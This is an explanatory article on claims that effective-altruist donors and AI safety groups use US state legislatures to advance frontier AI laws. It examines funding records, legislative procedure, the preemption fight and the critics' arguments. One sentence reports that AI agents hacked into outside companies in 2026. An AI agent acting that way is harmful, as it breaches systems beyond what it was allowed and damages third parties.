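# The accusation that effective altruists use US state legislatures to advance an AI safety agenda

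## Effective altruism, AI safety groups and how state laws are made

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some of its donors and members came to see advanced artificial intelligence as a danger to human survival, and organisations with ties to them now lobby for AI safety laws in US state legislatures. Critics in the technology industry and the Trump administration describe these organisations as a network that uses the states as testing grounds for an ideological programme. Supporters of the bills say the rules are modest, popular and in the public interest.

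### Effective altruism and longtermism

AFP traces the roots of effective altruism to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs to launch GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they do rather than by their overheads. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement has no overall leader or membership roll. Its main causes today are global poverty, farm animals and global catastrophic risk. Richard Chappell, a philosopher and proponent of effective altruism, called the last of these "the most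 controversial one".

That third cause owes much to longtermism, the view that the interests of people far in the future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The argument extends Singer's point from distance to time. If a life matters equally whenever it is lived, and far more people will live in the future than live now, then the loss from human extinction would include all those future lives as well as the present ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people are still to come. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would then save ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any health programme could save. The usual objection is that both numbers are guesses, and that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of lives can justify nearly anything.

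Effective altruists came to focus on AI partly through rationalism, a neighbouring movement that grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the two movements share many members and ideas. But someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a decade or two doesn't have to be a longtermist to want to prevent it, because it would harm people already alive. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette without appealing to the interests of distant generations.

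The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, badly damaged the movement's reputation. Bankman-Fried was a vocal supporter of EA who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. Before the collapse, he had been the best-known example of this practice, which EA writers had recommended and called "earning to give". His charitable fund, with MacAskill among its advisers, had promised large sums to longtermist projects, including AI safety. In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and billions of dollars turned out to be missing because he had let his own trading firm use it. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Leading effective altruists condemned the fraud, but critics asked whether the habit of judging actions by their expected results had helped him excuse the risks he took with other people's money.

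The name has been a political liability ever since, and people close to the movement often don't call themselves effective altruists. Anyone judging who belongs therefore has to rely on funding, careers or professed beliefs, which can lead to different conclusions.

### The organisations

Two funders recur in the dispute. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of GiveWell and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants focused on humanity's long-term survival, mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

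The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, is best known for its 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its separate Action Fund does the lobbying. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against biased algorithms, led by Sneha Revanur, who was then in high school. It now works on child safety and frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

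Secure AI Project is a small group that promotes AI safety bills, largely in the states. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, helped shape the 2026 Illinois law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend launched Americans for Responsible Innovation in March 2024. That group works mostly in Washington, D.C., and has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws.

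Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, appears in nearly every version of the accusation, though it is not an advocacy group. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Amodei says he is not part of EA, but AFP describes close ties, noting that Karnofsky of GiveWell was once his roommate and is now married to Daniela, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company.

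### From author to governor

A state bill needs a legislator to introduce it, usually called the "sponsor", or the "author" in California. The legislature's lawyers commonly write the proposal as a statute, and the leadership then refers it to a policy committee, which hears testimony in public and can amend the bill or decline to advance it. Bills that would cost the state money generally go to a fiscal committee too. If the full chamber passes the bill, the process repeats in the second chamber (every state but Nebraska has two). If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes.

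The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and has considerable leverage before deciding. In New York, the governor often signs on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes in its next session, so the final law may differ from the text passed in June. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but has not done so in more than four decades.

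Illinois's Senate Bill 315, carried by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, followed this course within a few months. In April 2026 an OpenAI representative told a Senate committee that the company was open to a coordinated approach led by the states. On 20 May TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in committee to the bill's requirement for outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. WTOP News reported that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Many bills don't get this far. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent the same year and then died in the state Senate.

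Most state legislators have few staff and little time. Utah's regular session, for example, lasts 45 days. This gives outside groups a chance to influence bills, and in California they have a recognised role as sponsors. A sponsor brings a legislator an idea, often with draft wording, and then finds witnesses, collects letters of support and helps to negotiate amendments. The legislator can still change the bill or drop it. Unions, trade associations, cities and charities all sponsor bills, and committee analyses normally name the sponsor.

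Sponsorship is therefore good evidence that a group influenced a bill, but weak evidence that the group controlled it and no evidence of secrecy. In states without the custom of sponsorship, outside drafting is harder to trace, and researchers have to rely on emails, testimony or a participant's own account.

### Who may spend what, and who must say so

The groups on both sides of the dispute take several legal forms, and what an outsider can find out about a group depends on its form. The numbers in the names of the first two forms refer to sections of the federal tax code.

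| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on bills | Limited | No fixed limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function |
| Election campaigns | None for or against candidates | Lawful, but not as the group's main activity | No spending limit, but no coordination with candidates |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | Generally no | No |
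| Public list of donors | Generally no, except for private foundations | Generally no | Yes |

A charity can opt for a tax rule that lets it spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on its mission, and smaller shares of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. Research and general education about AI risk do not count towards the limit unless they urge a position on particular legislation. Because of this limit, an organisation such as the Center for AI Safety keeps a charity for research and a separate 501(c)(4) for lobbying, an arrangement that is common across American politics.

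Super PACs are political committees that can raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. They must name their donors to election regulators, but when a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports only the nonprofit's name, not the names of its donors. Industry and pro-regulation donors both use these groups. Leading the Future is a super PAC financed by AI investors and executives, and Public First Action is a nonprofit that has taken money from Anthropic.

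In California, organisations that employ lobbyists must report what they spend and which bills they tried to influence. These reports rarely show where the money came from, and a donor's name may be missing only because the law did not require it.

### State laws and the fight over preemption, 2024 to 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have passed AI laws of their own. The AI industry and the White House have sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

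California's legislature passed the first major bill on frontier models, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The following May, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. Senate rules bar provisions unrelated to the budget from such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By March 2026, supporters of preemption had twice failed to pass it by attaching it to unrelated legislation, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

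Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, making California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier models. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. Eight days later Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act.

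An executive order directs federal agencies but does not repeal state statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point against each of the administration's moves. The order's effect depends on lawsuits and money. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. CBS News's *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes a memo setting out its legal grounds, including the claim that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In April the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. The Colorado law dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, not with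 catastrophic risk, and the state replaced it in May before any court had ruled.

Meanwhile the White House had asked Congress for a statute. Its framework of 20 March 2026, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen for three years state laws on how developers build AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that critics considered the building stage the most important for safety. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill a month later.

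Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas are the core of the state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

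The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the prospects again by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces the bar with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the start of December. A bar would block most of what the groups working in the states lobby for there, while a floor would leave them free to seek stricter laws.

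At a panel on 1 December, neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of Utah's HB 286, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Three days later, AP found lawmakers still divided over whether federal rules should preempt state ones. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act should follow on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in the Illinois law begin a year after that, according to the National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Congress therefore has time to preempt those duties before they take effect.

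## What the accusers claim

The conservative newsletter The Dossier published the fullest version of the accusation, *The AI Safety Racket*, soon after Utah's legislative session closed in March 2026. According to the article, rich donors from the effective altruism movement pay activist groups, which take a ready-made AI bill to a sympathetic Republican legislator. The groups present the bill as child protection and move fast so that it advances before anyone asks about the money. They allegedly do this in several states at once.

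Told as one story, the accusation is hard to test, because proof of any one part (the money, say) seems to confirm the rest. It breaks down into five claims, and some of them could be true while others are false:

1. The groups form a coordinated network.
2. The network originates the state bills.
3. The network uses states as testing grounds for wider rules.
4. The agenda comes from an ideology that the public does not share.
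5. The network hides its role.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest version of claim 1 is that a handful of donors pay for most of the groups, the same people move between them, and the groups agree on who does what. Shared donors alone don't establish this, because large funders often support organisations that disagree, and people with the same beliefs may act alike without consulting one another. Joint plans, common messaging or grants that depend on a policy position would be better evidence. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, gives a possible example: the Future of Life Institute paid the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. If groups took the same donors' money and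 then fought each other over a bill, that would count against the claim.

To establish claim 2, a critic needs a draft that a group wrote before the legislator took an interest, or emails in which the group supplies the text. Similar wording in two states is weak evidence, because statutes are public and legislators often copy them from other states. The Dossier calls Utah's HB 286 an almost word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. If so, the wording came from California, but that doesn't show who chose to use it. The claim would weaken if legislators had the idea first and then looked for help, or if the bills changed a great deal once other interests got involved.

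Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, made claim 3 in October 2025. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that safety groups wanted to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through a single state where they had influence. He meant California, where most of the leading developers are based, so a law there affects products sold everywhere. The Dossier alleges a different strategy, in which groups carry a bill from one state to the next. Either strategy could also be a test for a federal law. The advocates' own plans are the best evidence of what they intend. If a group asked Congress first and turned to the states only when Congress failed to act, "testing ground" would be a poor description.

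Claim 4 concerns where the agenda comes from and what the public thinks. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German organisation that promotes free markets, argues that the movement's ideological foundations "do not reflect a societal consensus", and it offers California's SB 1047 as perhaps the best example of the donors' influence. It may well be right that most people don't share the movement's philosophy. But someone can want an AI company to publish its safety plans without caring about people a million years from now, so the public could reject the philosophy and still support the bills. The claim is strongest where a rule makes sense only to someone who gives great weight to the far future. Lopsided votes and fairly worded polls in favour of a rule would weaken the claim.

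Front groups, misleading accounts of a bill's purpose and requests for secrecy would support claim 5. A missing donor list would not by itself, since the law seldom requires one. Published grants and lobbying registrations are evidence against the claim, and critics have relied on them heavily. Weiss-Blatt estimated in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She took the figures from those organisations' websites and public donation databases.

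### Politico and the fellows in Congress

The accusation first gained wide attention in Washington, from critics who wanted more rules for AI companies. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The three senators who led on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

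Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network's interest in extinction risk would distract lawmakers from harms AI systems were already causing, such as biased results, misinformation and weaker privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might not address both because there was a sense that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying ...".

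Several experts whom Open Philanthropy funded wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Raji also worried that this would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could afford to comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, countered that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies that already had vast resources and give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June, saying it "looks like picking winners".

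Politico also raised the question of disclosure. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the source of the fellows' money. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But in a 2022 document Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued ideological diversity. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank with millions in Open Philanthropy grants, emailed a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft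 was not yet final.

This is decent evidence for claims 1 and 5 as they apply to Washington, but weaker evidence about who writes the laws. Fellows appeared to have a direct part in drafting bills, but the senators' offices that answered Politico insisted that the members made the decisions. A fellow's work in a Senate office is also weak evidence about state legislatures. Critics brought the argument to the states in 2024, when they used it against SB 1047.

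### Sacks, the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and Anthropic's replies

The critics in Politico had feared that the network would spare technology companies from useful rules, but the Trump administration later thought it was burdening them with too many. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

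That October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", made the accusation against Anthropic. He was responding to an essay Clark had shared, in which Clark argued that people should admit that AI could threaten humanity before working out how to tame it. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

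Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the firms it regulates. A large AI company can pay for the lawyers and safety staff that a new law requires, but a small rival may not be able to. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic had opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then endorsed SB 53. Endorsing the bill does not show that Anthropic originated it, and showing that the company was "principally responsible" would require evidence about many other bills. Axios also pointed out that both sides were open to a charge of hypocrisy, since Sacks and other White House advisers came from moneyed technology interests and Anthropic was raising billions to build what it said it feared.

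The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress, and that a single federal standard would be better. He compared the transparency rules to labels on food and medicine. He also argued that encouraging responsible development now could avoid the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation that the nuclear industry faced.

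On 21 October, Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. 404 Media thought he was trying to calm investors. That may be so, but the exemption makes it hard to argue that the law was meant to crush small firms.

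The statement helps Anthropic less on claims 2 and 3. Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the exemption, so by his account it had some part in shaping the bill. He also wrote that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Critics can fairly cite both remarks. Still, Anthropic is hardly hiding its position, since it openly prefers a federal law and backs a state law in the meantime.

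Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". His endorsement is weak evidence because, as he acknowledged, his venture capital firm had invested in the company. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", which is no stronger as evidence because it had nothing to do with SB 53.

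In November Sacks extended his accusation from Anthropic to the whole movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his theory that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires, had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. The theory relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

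The map is useful evidence of common funding but much weaker evidence of coordination, since it includes university laboratories and blogs as well as campaigners. The $1 billion covers efforts to study the risk as well as to reduce it, so it is not a lobbying budget. Weiss-Blatt herself has identified at least one protest group outside the donors' network, Stop AI, which she describes as volunteer-run and short of money.

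As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show what the donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better argument against Sacks's claim. He told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction scenarios that the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that its work was nonpartisan.

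### From Republican statehouses to the White House memo

In 2026, The Dossier offered an explanation for why Republicans were sponsoring such bills. It argued that the activists were "leftist ideologue operatives" who hired local Republicans and talked about children to get California-style regulation past conservative legislators. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* extended the charge to fellowships, partly funded by Coefficient Giving, that place journalists in newsrooms. It also stressed that Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party.

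By April 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI czar and launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Platformer reported that a new frontier model that spring led administration officials to reconsider, for a time, their dismissal of AI risk. But in August Sacks repeated his claim that Amodei was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with, Fortune (2026) reported.

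The White House took up the attack in earnest in September. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked into outside companies. The Defense Department answered on X with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint that the movement used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration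 was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones, 2026) reproduces posts in which he described people who warn about AI as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". He predicted that the public would soon learn these people were working for others without America's interests at heart, but did not say for whom. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

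That month a memo about the movement also began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo is therefore evidence of what Trump's allies were arguing, not an official finding. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". (The mention of shrimp refers to effective altruists' work on animal welfare.) Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the memo lists the Amodeis' personal ties to the movement.

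Those ties are real, but both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of them to Dario Amodei. Its evidence is relevant almost entirely to claim 4, and mostly to the first half of that claim. Even if everything in it is true, the memo shows that some effective altruists hold unusual views, but not who drafted a bill in Illinois or why legislators voted for it.

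The campaign against "doomers" also has a disclosure problem. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked several anonymous X accounts that mock AI safety advocates to the industry super PAC Leading the Future. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after an affiliated nonprofit filed its founding papers, and it turned to the subject of AI around the time the nonprofit began campaigning in public. This timing is suggestive but doesn't prove a connection. The Dossier draws a similar inference from the timing of a campaign donation in Utah, and that inference deserves the same caution.

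### The critique from the left

Left-wing writers make several of the same claims but draw the opposite conclusion about policy. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) took Politico's findings as proof that the network served Silicon Valley, and described Open Philanthropy's money as "laundered" through Horizon. A writer in The Nation asked why Altman's AI safety proposals happened to protect established companies, and argued that the real threat was "the industry that controls our technology ecosystem".

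AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, has developed the argument furthest. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives in 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to call for more research in order to delay regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves differently, by flooding public debate with possible future dangers.

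AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a subtler version of claim 4. A policy against human extinction can look neutral, since hardly anyone disagrees that extinction would be bad. The organisation calls this an "illusion of neutrality", because focusing on imagined catastrophes draws attention away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify and from "legitimate democratic questions" about trade-offs. On this view, a frontier AI bill could be popular and still be ideological, since the ideology lies in what legislators choose to work on. The worry is more convincing about Congress, which can take up few issues at once, than about the states. Colorado, for example, had legislated on AI discrimination before California passed SB 53.

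### Three explanations that do not fit together

The accusers give three accounts of what the groups want. Michael and the memo describe sincere believers in a doomsday ideology. When Sacks speaks of regulatory capture, he describes a company that spreads fear to get ahead of its competitors. The Dossier describes disguised left-wing funding. A critic can find some support for each account, but they imply different behaviour by the groups.

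People who expect a catastrophe should want strict rules for Anthropic too, and some should want it to stop work. A company seeking commercial advantage should support only the rules that cost it less than they cost its rivals. Both kinds of supporter can back the same bill. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both wanted the shops closed on Sundays. But this kind of alliance is much looser than the single network of claim 1, and it should end when a bill starts to hurt Anthropic. The events of September 2026 also fit the capture theory poorly. Altman, Hassabis and Musk asked for slower development as well, which is odd if it would benefit Anthropic at its rivals' expense. This objection does not apply to a version of the theory in which all the large companies gain at the expense of small ones, which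 is closer to what Raji feared in 2023.

The left-wing explanation fits badly with the earliest criticism, because the same network can hardly be both the main force behind anti-discrimination rules and the main obstacle to them. According to MeriTalk, Sacks complained on a podcast in the autumn of 2025 that the states' "regulatory frenzy" was encouraging "woke AI", and he pointed to laws in California and Colorado. He feared that state laws would push diversity requirements onto developers. Raji and Venkatasubramanian, however, had attacked the effective altruists for drawing attention away from bias.

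There is better evidence that the movement's members lean left. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum in which about 70 percent did, and Moskovitz's donations to Democrats are on public record. Neither fact shows that an AI bill serves a partisan purpose. The Dossier gets around this by treating Republican support as part of the disguise. By that reasoning, a sponsor from either party is proof of a left-wing agenda, so no sponsor could count as evidence against the theory.

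## Evidence from funding, staff and campaign records

Most of the case for a coordinated network comes from public records. Critics start with a group that lobbied for a bill, look up its donors and their other grants, and check where the group's staff used to work. They treat two organisations as connected if they share a funder or a person. Investigative reporters use the same method on oil companies and drug makers, and it is legitimate in principle, but how much each connection proves depends on the record behind it.

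| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | Amounts, dates and stated purposes | Gifts from funders that publish nothing |
| Tax filings | Grants that a foundation or charity made | Most donors to charities, and anything very recent |
| Staff biographies | Past employers, fellowships, board seats | What the person believes or does now |
| Lobbying registers | Lobbyists, their clients, dates of registration | Conversations and draft bills |
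| Campaign-finance reports | Donors to candidates and super PACs | Donors to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC |

A charity's donors are generally private, so critics have to search the tax filings of foundations that might have given to it. This tends to turn up donors they already suspected, and it misses individuals altogether. Giving through an intermediary can also hide the original donor. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of that organisation's institutional donors, includes $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023. The foundation manages charitable accounts for many wealthy people, and the entry does not identify whose money it was.

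### Grants to the Center for AI Safety

Some of the best-documented funding in the dispute went from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the first of the four grants below and links to the rest. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* gives the date of the second.

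| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for general support |

The four grants total $12,485,288 in less than a year. Open Philanthropy recommended them and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, paid them, so each grant appears in both organisations' databases. Grantable also lists the November 2022 award under 2023, so someone adding up figures from all three sources could count that award three times.

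Open Philanthropy described the Center's work in 2022 as technical research and "field-building" (drawing people into the subject). For the two general support grants of 2023, it also listed advocacy, so it knew it was supporting more than research. But the money went to the charity, not to the separate Action Fund that lobbies, and the recipient of general support decides how to spend the money.

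An exit grant is a funder's last payment before it stops supporting an organisation, and Open Philanthropy expected this one to cover about a year of operations. That year covered the whole fight over SB 1047, California's first frontier bill, which the Action Fund co-sponsored. Coefficient's money was therefore probably still paying some of the charity's expenses while its lobbying arm worked on the bill. The grants are much weaker evidence about the laws of 2025 and 2026, unless Coefficient later resumed its support. Grant records also do not show personal investments, which were the subject of a conflict-of-interest charge that critics of SB 1047 made against the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks.

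Jaan Tallinn is a firmer link between the groups. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography written for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. He also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute. Board members vote on budgets and leadership, so his seats are better evidence of influence than an old grant.

### Encode and Secure AI Project

Encode formally sponsored SB 53 and says it helped pass the New York and Illinois laws. Few groups have been as active on state frontier AI bills, so its funding is a good test of the accusation.

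Encode's *Donate* page names seven institutional funders. Two of them, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, focus on existential risk. The other five are more typical funders for a youth-led charity: the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the We Are Family Foundation, America's Promise Alliance and the Archewell Foundation, founded by Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Encode gives no amounts, so the list does not show which funder gave the most.

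The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* lists some of Encode's funding. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tax filings for 2024 show $125,000 from Hopelab, which belongs to the same group, and $100,000 from Heising-Simons, whose founders are large donors to the Democratic Party.

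The Examiner, a conservative outlet, cited these donors to argue that Encode belongs to the progressive left. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, later cited the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to argue that Encode is part of effective altruism. Each picked the donors that suited its argument. Encode has funders of both kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a handful of effective altruists pay for everything, although one of them could still be its largest donor today.

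Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies such as Anthropic. It accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees and says it has received them from employees of every frontier developer. Secure AI Project also says it refuses corporate money, but that rule would not exclude a foundation like Moskovitz's.

The Examiner reported that Encode's staff have worked for Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and for a Quaker lobbying group. Its California policy lead previously worked for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. This tie is more relevant than the others to the question of who shapes legislation, because a former aide knows how Wiener's office works and whom to call. But such moves are routine in state capitals, and the policy lead went from a legislator's office to an advocacy group, the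 opposite direction from the Horizon fellows in Washington.

The Examiner also accused Encode of hiding its politics. Revanur's LinkedIn profile no longer listed an internship with the campaign of Cori Bush, a left-wing former congresswoman, and old posts criticising immigration enforcement had disappeared from Encode's blog. Encode may well have hidden progressive views in order to work with Republicans, but that would not amount to hiding effective altruist money, since Encode names those funders on its website.

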